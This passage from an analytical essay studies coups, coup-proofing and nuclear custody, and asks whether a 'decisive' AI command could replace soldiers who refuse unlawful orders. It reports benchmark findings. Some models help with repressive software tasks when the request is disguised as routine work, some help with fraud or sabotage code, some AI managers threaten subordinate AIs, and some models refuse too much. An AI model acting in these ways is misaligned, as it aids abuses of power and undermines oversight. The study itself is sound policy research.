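Albrecht and colleagues sort coup leaders by whether they belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank, and also find that insiders succeeded much more often than outsiders. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel in both of his Egyptian coups, but they count him as an outsider in 1952 and as an insider in 1954, when he sat on the ruling junta. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, likewise found higher success rates where the central military leadership supported the plotters. Lower-ranking plotters can still succeed. Aslan (2020), in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, examined four attempts by junior and middle-ranking officers. The 1960 attempt succeeded, while those in 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed.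 Aslan finds that Singh's account helps explain the difference.

Critics question how widely Singh's account applies. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin only in 1950. Orbach points to an attempted coup in Tokyo in February 1936, when more than a thousand soldiers occupied part of the city and some senior generals wavered. Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down, and beliefs about who had the right to rule decided the outcome, because no officer who thought him divine could keep supporting it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a 1967 attempt in Ghana that Singh also describes, in which the plotters controlled the message but failed because loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

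These objections qualify the theory more than they refute it. The emperor's order also let every officer in Tokyo see what the others were likely to do. But if legitimacy shapes what officers expect of one another, a long record of civilian rule protects a country in a way that Singh's model alone leaves out.

### Rival forces

Rulers who fear a coup often use counterbalancing, in which a presidential guard, militarised police force or militia answers to them separately from the regular military. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies the practice, explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that such a force counts as a counterweight only if it is outside the military's chain of command and close enough to the centres of power to intercept a coup.

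In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether rulers can protect themselves from coups by counterbalancing the army with rival security forces. She extended the study in a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and press reports to trace the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including who supervised each force and where it was stationed. She also compared sixteen coup attempts, twelve that failed and four that succeeded. Attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces to counter the army.

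She considered two explanations. Separate forces might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since the commanders of a guard and an army rarely meet. Alternatively, members of the other force might resist because they expect the new rulers to disband it. The sixteen cases mostly support the second explanation. A counterweight thus gives some armed people a reason to fight for the government even when they think the plotters will probably win.

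Counterweights do not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (2020), published by the Page 99 Test, describes how this happened in Ghana. President Kwame Nkrumah had built up a guard regiment and sought parliament's approval for a popular militia, officially to help the independence struggle in Rhodesia. Officers also heard rumours that he would enlarge the guard again. They concluded that he meant to replace them and overthrew him in February 1966.

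The kind of force seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that new militias and intelligence services were followed by a higher risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no clear link. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and survived. De Bruin also found that coups were more likely to grow into civil wars where a rival armed force existed, because that force could fight back.

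It is uncertain whether a new force causes the next coup. A president may create a guard because he hears that his officers are restless, and those officers might have moved against him anyway. De Bruin says that her data cannot rule this out. Separate research still supports her main warning. In a book note for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the economist Gutmann writes that his own work left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that coups became less frequent in the Middle East, but that a ruler's risk of being overthrown in one during his time in office stayed constant, even where he had taken precautions.

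Whether a new guard makes a ruler safer depends on how it changes both the chance of a coup attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of overthrow is 5 percent. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent. If resentment of the guard raises the chance of an attempt to 14 percent, the risk of overthrow falls to 4.2 percent. If it raises the chance to 18 percent, the risk rises to 5.4 percent.

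De Bruin's evidence also comes mostly from places unlike the United States. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), an interview about the book, that it concerns countries with weaker norms against coups and does not deal with self-coups. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about 29 coups and attempts after 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking. Rich, long-established democracies have had too few coups for anyone to estimate with any precision what a counterweight would do in one.

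Counterweights can also help a ruler abuse power. The rulers De Bruin studied used them to stay in office, and many were dictators. She notes that such forces can encourage repression of civilians. A force that answers only to the president protects him from officers who defy him, but he could also use it if regular officers refused to carry out an unlawful order.

### Algiers, April 1961

Among the nuclear cases, France comes closest to being a rich democracy. On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired generals, led by Maurice Challe, seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. More than 1,000 kilometres to the south, at Reggane in the Sahara, a French team had an atomic device ready for a test. They detonated it on 25 April, while the revolt continued. The yield was less than a kiloton, lower than they had expected.

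People have speculated about the timing ever since. In some accounts the rebels wanted the officer in charge to save the bomb for them, and in others de Gaulle brought the test forward so that they could not take it. The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais, who has investigated the affair, takes the danger seriously enough to ask whether it was a "nuclear coup". The timing alone does not prove any of this, because the team was already preparing a test and a government under threat would have had good reason not to postpone it.

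The French military and its civilian scientists jointly held the device at Reggane, a remote base in the territory where the revolt was taking place. The people there could set it off in place, but it was a test device on a tower, not a bomb that a crew could load onto an aircraft, and France had no nuclear bombers in service until 1964. If the rebels had reached the device, they could have used it to threaten, bargain or claim a symbol of power, but they could hardly have attacked Paris with it.

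The revolt failed for reasons that fit Singh's account well. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios. Many officers had been waiting to see which way others would go, and they learned from the broadcast that the conscripts would probably not follow the rebels. The generals lost their support within days, and the bomb played no visible part in this.

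Detonating the device ensured that the rebels could never capture it. A government could try the same with a decisive AI by deleting the model weights as a revolt approached, but this would work only if no other copy existed.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, some of the men responsible for the Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal, the largest in the world, tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev. The leaders of the coup attempt included Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. On 18 August they confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications.

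Soviet leaders controlled the arsenal partly through three briefcases, assigned to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each briefcase linked its holder to the warning and command network, through which he could give permission for a launch. The General Staff would then pass the order and the codes to the forces. When the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications, he could no longer use his briefcase. The other two belonged to Yazov, the defence minister and a leader of the coup, and to Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, whose headquarters remained under Yazov's authority.

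For about three days, the lawful president could not take part in a launch decision, while people trying to replace him had access to the system. Outsiders do not know for certain whether Yazov and Moiseyev could have completed a launch without him. The General Staff controlled the codes, which suggests that the need for presidential permission was more a rule for its officers to follow than a physical barrier. The crews held the missiles but depended on codes from Moscow, so having the weapons gave them little independent power.

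The nuclear system does not seem to have helped the plotters at all. They had tanks in Moscow and, on Singh's reading, far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who opposed them from the parliament building. But Yeltsin's supporters spread the message that the coup's leaders were old and isolated and that their troops were deserting. The leaders came to doubt that soldiers would obey, cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and gave up soon afterwards. Powell and Thyne count the coup as a failure because it lasted well under seven days.

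The Strategy Bridge calls the coup's failure a puzzle because all the high-level officers supported the plotters. This overstates their support, since Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the air force, opposed the coup. The plotters still had the defence minister, the KGB and the launch system, but these were of little use once they could not rely on soldiers to fire on a crowd. Threatening Moscow with a nuclear weapon would have made no sense, because they wanted to govern from there.

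### Pakistan and India

Pakistan is a clearer example of a successful coup in a nuclear state. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 12 October 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to dismiss the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was flying home from Sri Lanka. Soldiers took over the state television headquarters and the airport at Karachi, and had arrested Sharif by the end of the evening.

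The army already dominated the nuclear programme by then. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, later described a meeting in July 1999, during a border war with India. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his own military was preparing nuclear missiles, and Sharif seemed taken aback. Musharraf denied that the military had made any such preparations, so the exchange does not prove that the army acted without Sharif's knowledge. But it suggests that a civilian leader might know little about weapons that soldiers kept.

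In 2000 Musharraf's government in Pakistan set up a National Command Authority, in which civilian ministers sit with the service chiefs. The prime minister has chaired it since 2009. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the weapons day to day, and an army officer has usually run it. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of commander of strategic forces, filled by an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. Formally, a civilian leads the body that decides whether to use the weapons, but the army has custody of them and most of the expertise.

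India gives civilians a larger share of control. Its government announced in January 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise a nuclear strike. A military command handles the missiles and aircraft, but for many years civilian atomic scientists kept the nuclear cores separate, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission once kept its capsules. India has reduced that separation as it has put weapons on submarines and stored some missiles in sealed canisters, since neither system works well if someone has to install the core first. An Indian prime minister therefore relies less than before on physical separation and more on orders and codes.

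In both Pakistan and India, the custody of nuclear weapons followed from the existing balance between soldiers and civilians. Pakistan's army took power in 1958 and 1977, before the country had a bomb, and India's army had stayed out of government for decades before India built an arsenal. The two cases therefore do not show that military custody leads to coups or that civilian custody prevents them. Custody may since have reinforced the existing balance, by giving Pakistan's army another area that civilians cannot easily enter, but two countries are not enough to measure such an effect.

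| Case | Who held the weapon | Who could use it | Did possession change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, 1961 | Soldiers and scientists at the test site | The test team, but only where the device stood | No sign that it did |
| Moscow, 1991 | Missile and bomber crews | Crews, with codes from the General Staff; the president was cut off | No |
| Pakistan, 1999 | The army, in practice | Probably the army, with unclear civilian control | No; the army took power with ordinary troops |
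| India | Scientists and a military command | The military, on the political council's authority | No coup to test it |

Four cases are too few to support an estimate of risk. Nuclear weapons did not decide a struggle for the government in any of them, probably because such weapons are nearly useless against rivals in one's own capital.

### An AI command among other armed bodies

A decisive AI would not have this limitation, so whether an AI command resembled the guards and militias in De Bruin's data would depend on how powerful the system was.

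If the system were strong but the army could still defeat the command, it might serve as one more counterweight. Its position in the state would then matter. An American combatant command is inside the regular chain of command, so it would not meet De Bruin's definition. A civilian agency with the same AI might meet it. Its staff would have a reason to resist a military coup, since the new rulers would probably take the system from them. (Splitting an AI among several custodians is a more elaborate version of this idea.)

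De Bruin's warning about new forces would also apply, perhaps more urgently. Ghana's officers feared that a militia would gradually replace them. Officers who learned that a rival body would have a decisive AI in six months would have to expect any later resistance to fail. The most dangerous period might therefore come before the system worked, when the army could still stop it. Officers who believed they were protecting the constitution might feel as much pressure to act as ambitious ones.

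Once the system worked, the other armed bodies could no longer check the AI command. In Singh's account, officers watch each other during a coup because the outcome depends on what most of them do. If one command could defeat them all, their expectations about each other would no longer affect the outcome. A guard regiment would still have a motive to resist, but it could not expect to succeed.

In practice, people would have to believe that the system was decisive. A general who claimed to control every network might win without using her AI system if other commanders believed her, just as a false broadcast can win a coup. If they did not believe her, she might have to demonstrate what it could do, and do great damage in the process. An AI much weaker than its reputation could therefore still bring down a government.

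The most useful lesson from the failed coups may be the importance of controlling communications. De Gaulle reached conscripts through their radios. Yeltsin's supporters got their version of events out of Moscow, and in 2016 President Erdogan addressed Turkey through an aide's iPhone after rebels took over the state broadcaster. In all three cases the plotters left at least one channel open. The general's system might close nearly all channels at once, even before it was powerful enough to defeat an army.

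Every coup in these records also needed many people. Even when no tanks appeared, as in Thailand in 2014, the threat depended on soldiers who would come if their commanders called them. Drivers, guards and signals staff had to do their jobs, and any of them could hesitate. Capozza's *When Coups Win* develops a model in which arms, command and closeness to the centre of power matter but sheer numbers do not. But the model concerns plotters who win over a divided elite. The coup leaders in Moscow had all three advantages and still gave up because they doubted their troops.

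No recorded coup has used machines in place of troops, so the observed success rate of about one-half is weak evidence of how such an attempt would turn out. In Moscow in 1991, the coup leaders had to consider whether soldiers would fire on the parliament. A general whose AI system could isolate the building without troops would need far fewer people to agree, and the hesitation that stopped the 1991 attack might never arise.

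## Surveys and experiments: do soldiers and AI models refuse unlawful orders?

Troops who hesitate can stop a coup, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The argument assumes that soldiers would sometimes refuse and that the AI systems would not. Surveys and experiments offer some evidence on both assumptions, although none involved a real order to overturn a constitution.

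### What American troops say they would refuse

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American service members and released the first results in August 2025. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered otherwise. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, according to The College Fix's *Taking cue from congressional Dems, UMass scholars ponder legality of Trump military orders*.

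The lab also let people describe in their own words when they would disobey. Charli Carpenter, the lab's director, and her doctoral student Geraldine Santoso discussed the answers in *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025). Just over 40 percent of respondents listed specific orders they would feel compelled to disobey. The most common answer, from 26 percent, was "harming civilians", and another 15 percent gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners.

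Respondents gave these answers unprompted, which makes them better evidence than answers chosen from a list. But they mostly describe flagrant crimes, and an order to cut communications in three states, with a legal opinion attached, looks quite different from an order to shoot civilians.

Some answers also bear on the danger of officers defying lawful civilian leaders. Some respondents wrote that they would disobey an immoral order, but a soldier may consider a lawful order immoral. Good Good Good's *4 out of 5 US troops surveyed understand their duty to disobey*, another reprint, adds that more troops named international law than American law as their standard. One respondent expected new laws to permit Trump's illegal orders, and another wrote, "We are not required to obey such laws." A soldier who thinks this way might resist an elected government whose laws he dislikes, as well as a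 tyrant.

If the sample was random, the 80 percent figure is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Whether respondents would do what they say is much less certain, and Carpenter calls this question "murkier" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. In Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, she and Santoso point out that the military conditions its troops to obey and does not train them in legal nuance.

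People are poor at predicting obedience. In Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale, published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Psychology students who heard the plan expected about 1 percent of people to continue to the highest level, but 26 of the 40 volunteers did. The volunteers were civilians with no legal duty to refuse, so the result is not an estimate of how many soldiers would obey. But it suggests that the 80 percent in the Amherst survey is closer to the share of troops who know the rule than to the share who would act on it.

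### The dispute over unlawful orders

The survey came out three months before Senator Mark Kelly and fellow Democrats released a video that Trump called seditious. In a later censure letter, Hegseth accused Kelly of having "undermined the chain of command" and "counseled disobedience", according to Rizzo in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

The administration's best argument is that the lawmakers didn't identify a specific illegal order, and that one of them said she wasn't aware of any. A general warning might lead some soldiers to doubt legal orders, and a few might refuse them.

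Kelly's lawyers replied that the video restated settled military law. The lawmakers also had particular operations in mind. Cole reports that the commander of Southern Command and allies including Britain had questioned the legality of American strikes on suspected drug boats, and that courts were hearing challenges to the use of the National Guard in Democratic-led cities.

In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington refused to indict the six lawmakers, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment. Hegseth had pursued only Kelly because he alone was formally retired from the military and so under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. Leon's reasoning protects the speech of retired officers, but the people who would have to refuse an order are serving members, and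 the military may still punish them for comments it considers insubordinate.

The dismissals of senior officers and military lawyers in early 2025 had already removed many of the people an officer might consult about a doubtful order. Hegseth had earlier called for removing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and generals who promoted diversity programmes. He told reporters that he did not want the lawyers to become roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. A president may lawfully choose his senior officers and has some reason to want lawyers who do not obstruct lawful policy. Critics objected that a lawyer who fears dismissal is less likely to tell a commander that an order is illegal.

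No survey has measured how the dismissals or the Kelly case affected willingness to refuse orders. In Feaver's terms, though, both probably raised the punishment an officer expects for refusing an order, lawful or not.

### Tests of AI models on abuses of power

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) running a military system would refuse an unlawful order from a president. The closest tests measure whether models will help with repression or with taking power from other people.

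In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Hall gave five frontier models 138 scenarios in March 2026, including requests to build a mass surveillance system and to spread strategic disinformation. AI judges scored each answer out of 5, and Hall counted a score of at least 4 as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

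The models resisted less when Hall used euphemisms. When he presented the request as a routine change to existing software, all five complied nearly every time, even though the software's repressive purpose was obvious. GPT-5.4, for instance, repaired a fault in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In one of the very few refusals, Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for targeting dissidents.

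The software result matters most for an AI command, because its staff would probably give the system technical tasks without saying that they were overturning an election. An order to isolate three states could reach the model as a list of changes to network settings, and a model that evaluated each change separately might not refuse any of them.

Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human raters, and developers have since released newer models. He reports in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic now trains and evaluates its models on his scenarios and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them. Training on a test usually raises the score but makes it a worse guide to how a model will respond to unfamiliar requests. Hall therefore wants scenarios that developers have not seen.

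*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 495,936 responses from 24 American and Chinese models. When a user wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 23.6 percent of the time on average. They refused 13.8 percent of the time when the user wanted to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent when it was from a whole society. Even so, they gave at least some useful help with most attempts to take power from a society.

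These requests did not specify any means, so the test measured the models' reluctance to shift power, not their ability to recognise a crime. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. The models that refused the most power grabs also tended to refuse the most control requests, which shifted nobody's power but might prompt a refusal for other reasons. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be general caution, which might also lead a model in an AI command to block a president's lawful orders.

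Aithos' *Claude Opus 4.8 still violates EU law, but less often than predecessors* comes closer to testing unlawful orders, because its scenarios contain instructions that a model cannot follow without breaking European Union law. Opus 4.8 obeyed the law in 63 percent of the scenarios, compared with 54 percent for Opus 4.7, the best performer in earlier tests. The violations were commercial, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, so a model might behave differently if asked to help with a coup.

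### Who gives the instruction

A company or agency that operates a model can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, before anyone makes a request. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies, found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened those tendencies, and that only two of the 17 models were robust to it. In an AI command, the general's staff or the president's appointees would presumably write the system prompt, so the people the model might need to resist could shape its answers in advance.

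A model also has trouble knowing who is speaking to it. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model. An officer could check such a claim by telephone, but a model can check it only if its designers have given it a way to contact someone and a reason to use it.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested whether twelve models would follow instructions even when this reduced their payoff. Seven accepted correction but could also be exploited, and only two accepted correction without being exploitable. Civilian control needs something like those two, an agent that stops when its lawful superiors tell it to but does not do whatever anyone asks. The test was small and abstract, but it suggests that developers rarely achieve this combination.

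A model's refusal can also serve an abusive government. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that those developed in China were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even in support of the government. The study cannot show that Chinese regulation caused this pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models refused 34 percent of requests to criticise governments in restrictive countries, compared with 14 percent for permissive ones.

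*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when an illegitimate authority made the rules. Suppose the general's deputy asked the AI system to help her delay the president's order until a court could hear the case. A model that behaves this way might refuse to help her and carry out the order.

A model can also obey too readily in one setting and defy its users in another. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that helped with fraud and others that sabotaged code. The case studies use constructed scenarios, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

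### Models built for military use

Developers of military models tend to treat refusal as a fault. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tests 31 public and three military models. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main test set, choosing questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, many of them about violence, terrorism or weapons. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 percent. When the researchers modified one military model to suppress refusals, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2 percent.

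The paper's stated goal for closed military models is zero refusals, with good reason, since a soldier under fire may need to know how a weapon works. But a model that never refuses offers no protection against an unlawful order. The goal makes sense only if officers, lawyers and courts do all the refusing, and an AI command might have few officers.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on the laws and rules that govern military operations, found far fewer refusals. Among the 20 models it lists, accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent, and the most questions any model refused was nine, or 1.7 percent. The refusal rate is probably so far below 98.2 percent because the questions are different. A model that will not describe how to attack a target may still explain when the law allows an attack.

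High accuracy on *ARMOR 2025* shows that a model can often identify the correct rule, but not that it would follow the rule if a commander told it to do something else. The Amherst survey has the same limitation for soldiers.

*ARMOR 2025* counts refusal as a failure, even though the few refusals clustered around serious matters, such as whom troops may attack and how they must treat detainees. A refusal there can leave a soldier without guidance when he most needs it, but it would also hinder a commander who wants to break the rules. Eliminating refusals would therefore remove a safeguard, and the accuracy score does not measure that loss.

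### Deference to AI advice

Officers in an AI command might keep the right to refuse orders but rely on the AI for information about the situation and advice on whether an order is lawful. If they defer to bad advice, the right to refuse does little to keep them from carrying out unlawful orders. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias" and the tendency to distrust it even when it is right "algorithm aversion."

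Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. How far people deferred also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

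On this evidence, a short course on AI might make a sceptical officer too trusting. But the participants were members of the public with no military career at stake, so the size of the effect among officers is uncertain. An officer who could face a court-martial might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it because it gives him an excuse.

Instead of testing volunteers, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses three case studies to examine real accidents, including air defence incidents in the Army and Navy. It concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, but that training, design and procedures can reduce it. The case studies cannot show how often people overrule a faulty machine, because successful corrections rarely lead to an investigation.

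Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI, but Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that people may delegate too much of their thinking to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Both are arguments rather than experiments. Experience would help most with errors that officers can see. An AI command might never have dealt with a disputed election, so its staff would have had no chance to learn when the system's legal advice was wrong.

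### Two hundred officers and two hundred copies

Soldiers disagree with one another, which makes them a better safeguard as a group than their individual judgement would suggest. Suppose, hypothetically, that an operation needs at least 190 of a general's 200 officers, so it fails if more than ten refuse. Each officer has a 10 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order and a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful one. If they decide independently, about 20 will refuse the unlawful order, which is enough to stop it almost every time. About four will refuse the lawful order, so it will nearly always go ahead.

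Two hundred copies of a model that all answered alike would lack this advantage. Together they would be no better than one officer, unless the model itself was much better.

| Who carries out the order | Chance of stopping an unlawful order | Chance of blocking a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| 200 officers who decide independently | about 99% | under 1% |
| 200 identical copies with an officer's error rates | 10% | 2% |
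| 200 identical copies of a much better model | 99% | 0.1% |

Real officers influence one another, which can weaken this protection but can also encourage refusal. In a later version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as participants refused to continue, and only four of the 40 volunteers then went on to the highest shock. An officer who openly refuses may therefore give others the courage to refuse.

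Copies of a model can also exchange messages, but this may not help a copy that refuses. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which one AI managed another that would not complete a task. Anthropic's models made no threats, while models from every other developer tested threatened the subordinate. If a military command used AI at several levels, one system might press another to drop its objection before any person heard about it.

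Copies of a model don't answer exactly alike in practice, because small changes in wording can change the response. This variation mostly helps the person giving the order. If a model refused an improper request 90 percent of the time, and ten different wordings had independent chances of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65 percent. A soldier would remember the earlier attempts and could report them, but a fresh copy of the model would know about them only if the system kept a record and showed it to the copy.

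The main reply in favour of machines (bottom row of the table) is that thorough testing could produce a model that refuses unlawful orders far more reliably than any officer. Two of the five models Hall tested resisted all his direct requests, a better record than could be expected from a group of frightened soldiers.

A model that refused every unlawful order in tests would refuse more reliably than a soldier if the tests resembled the orders it would receive and nobody could change the model or its instructions afterwards. Current evidence supports neither condition. The two models that resisted every direct request complied with almost all of Hall's software requests, and *AuAu* found that a system prompt could change how most models responded.

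Developers can also change a model's refusals quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users in fields such as biology. Refusals can change in either direction between versions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful ideas when asked to. In the earlier round, even the most cautious model had tried about a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every such request.

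Someone must also decide which orders the model should refuse. Hall raises the objection that a private company should not dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. A model also cannot always distinguish repression from ordinary administration, because the difference may depend on information it does not have. If a company trained the general's system to refuse any order that affected an election, the system might stop a president from seizing power but might also stop him from protecting polling stations against a foreign cyberattack.

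Hall also thinks the head of an AI company or a powerful official could always get around a model's safeguards. If the president already had an obedient version of the general's system, her officers could stop him only if he needed one of them to install it.

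## Observed practice: who holds frontier AI in US defence

Installing a frontier model in the US armed forces usually takes a commercial developer, a cloud company and the civilian officials who approve the software. No uniformed command appears to have built or own such a model.

### The models and the networks they run on

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. Perez reports in *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform* that the first model was Google's Gemini for Government. The platform meets the security standard for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Officials presented it mainly as a tool for daily office work.

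Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company later fell out with the Pentagon and sued, so its arrangements are unusually well documented, mainly in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. In July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

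AI also helps the military choose targets. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* describes the Maven Smart System as an AI-powered platform for intelligence and targeting. The American military used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran. The rate at which officers rejected its proposals remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officers checked the proposals or deferred to them.

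### Custody of a copy

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department test the model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the copy, switch it off or see what users ask it. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

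This description comes from Anthropic's own head of public sector work, but the government did not rebut it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, declared on 17 March 2026 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

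| Power over Claude Gov | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Running it and reading users' requests | The department and its contractors |
| Approving a new version | The department, after tests with cloud companies |
| Altering or shutting down a copy in use | Not Anthropic |
| Training the next version | Anthropic |
| Removing it from military systems | The department |

The department and its contractors therefore have custody of a working copy of Claude Gov as well as a licence to use it. They depend on Anthropic, which keeps the original, for the next version. It is less clear who owns the computers that store the copy. If a cloud company does, its engineers may have closer physical access to the weights than any officer does.

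Gemini on GenAI.mil looks more like licensed access, since it is a Google Cloud product linked to Google Search. A company that runs its model as a service can usually cut the customer off, as Musk could withhold Starlink in Crimea. Once a company has delivered a copy, it can only refuse to send a better one, which still gives it some leverage while models improve quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which the department cannot meet without the companies' help.

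Removing a model from military systems is slow even when the defence department wants it gone. In March 2026 the department's chief information officer gave military offices 180 days to remove Claude. A president who found a command misusing a decisive AI could hardly wait that long.

Claude Gov also has modest monitoring that gives each request a risk score and records it, but cannot block the request. Anthropic cannot see the scores. If only the department can read them, they would do little to expose misconduct that the department's leaders had ordered.

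### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. In a subsection on replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The dispute with Anthropic had started the previous autumn, when they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company's terms for defence users already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

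Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see whether the department complied. It would have had to rely on officials to respect the terms, or on someone inside to report a breach.

The restrictions were also narrow. If the general in the example used Claude to cut communications in three states, neither restriction would clearly apply, since she would not be conducting surveillance and the system would not be choosing whom to kill. An "any lawful use" clause would help even less, because it does not settle who decides what is lawful, which is the point in dispute in her case.

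### The designation and the two lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the department would have no reason to compel the supply of a model it considered too dangerous to use.

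Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this wider boycott. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

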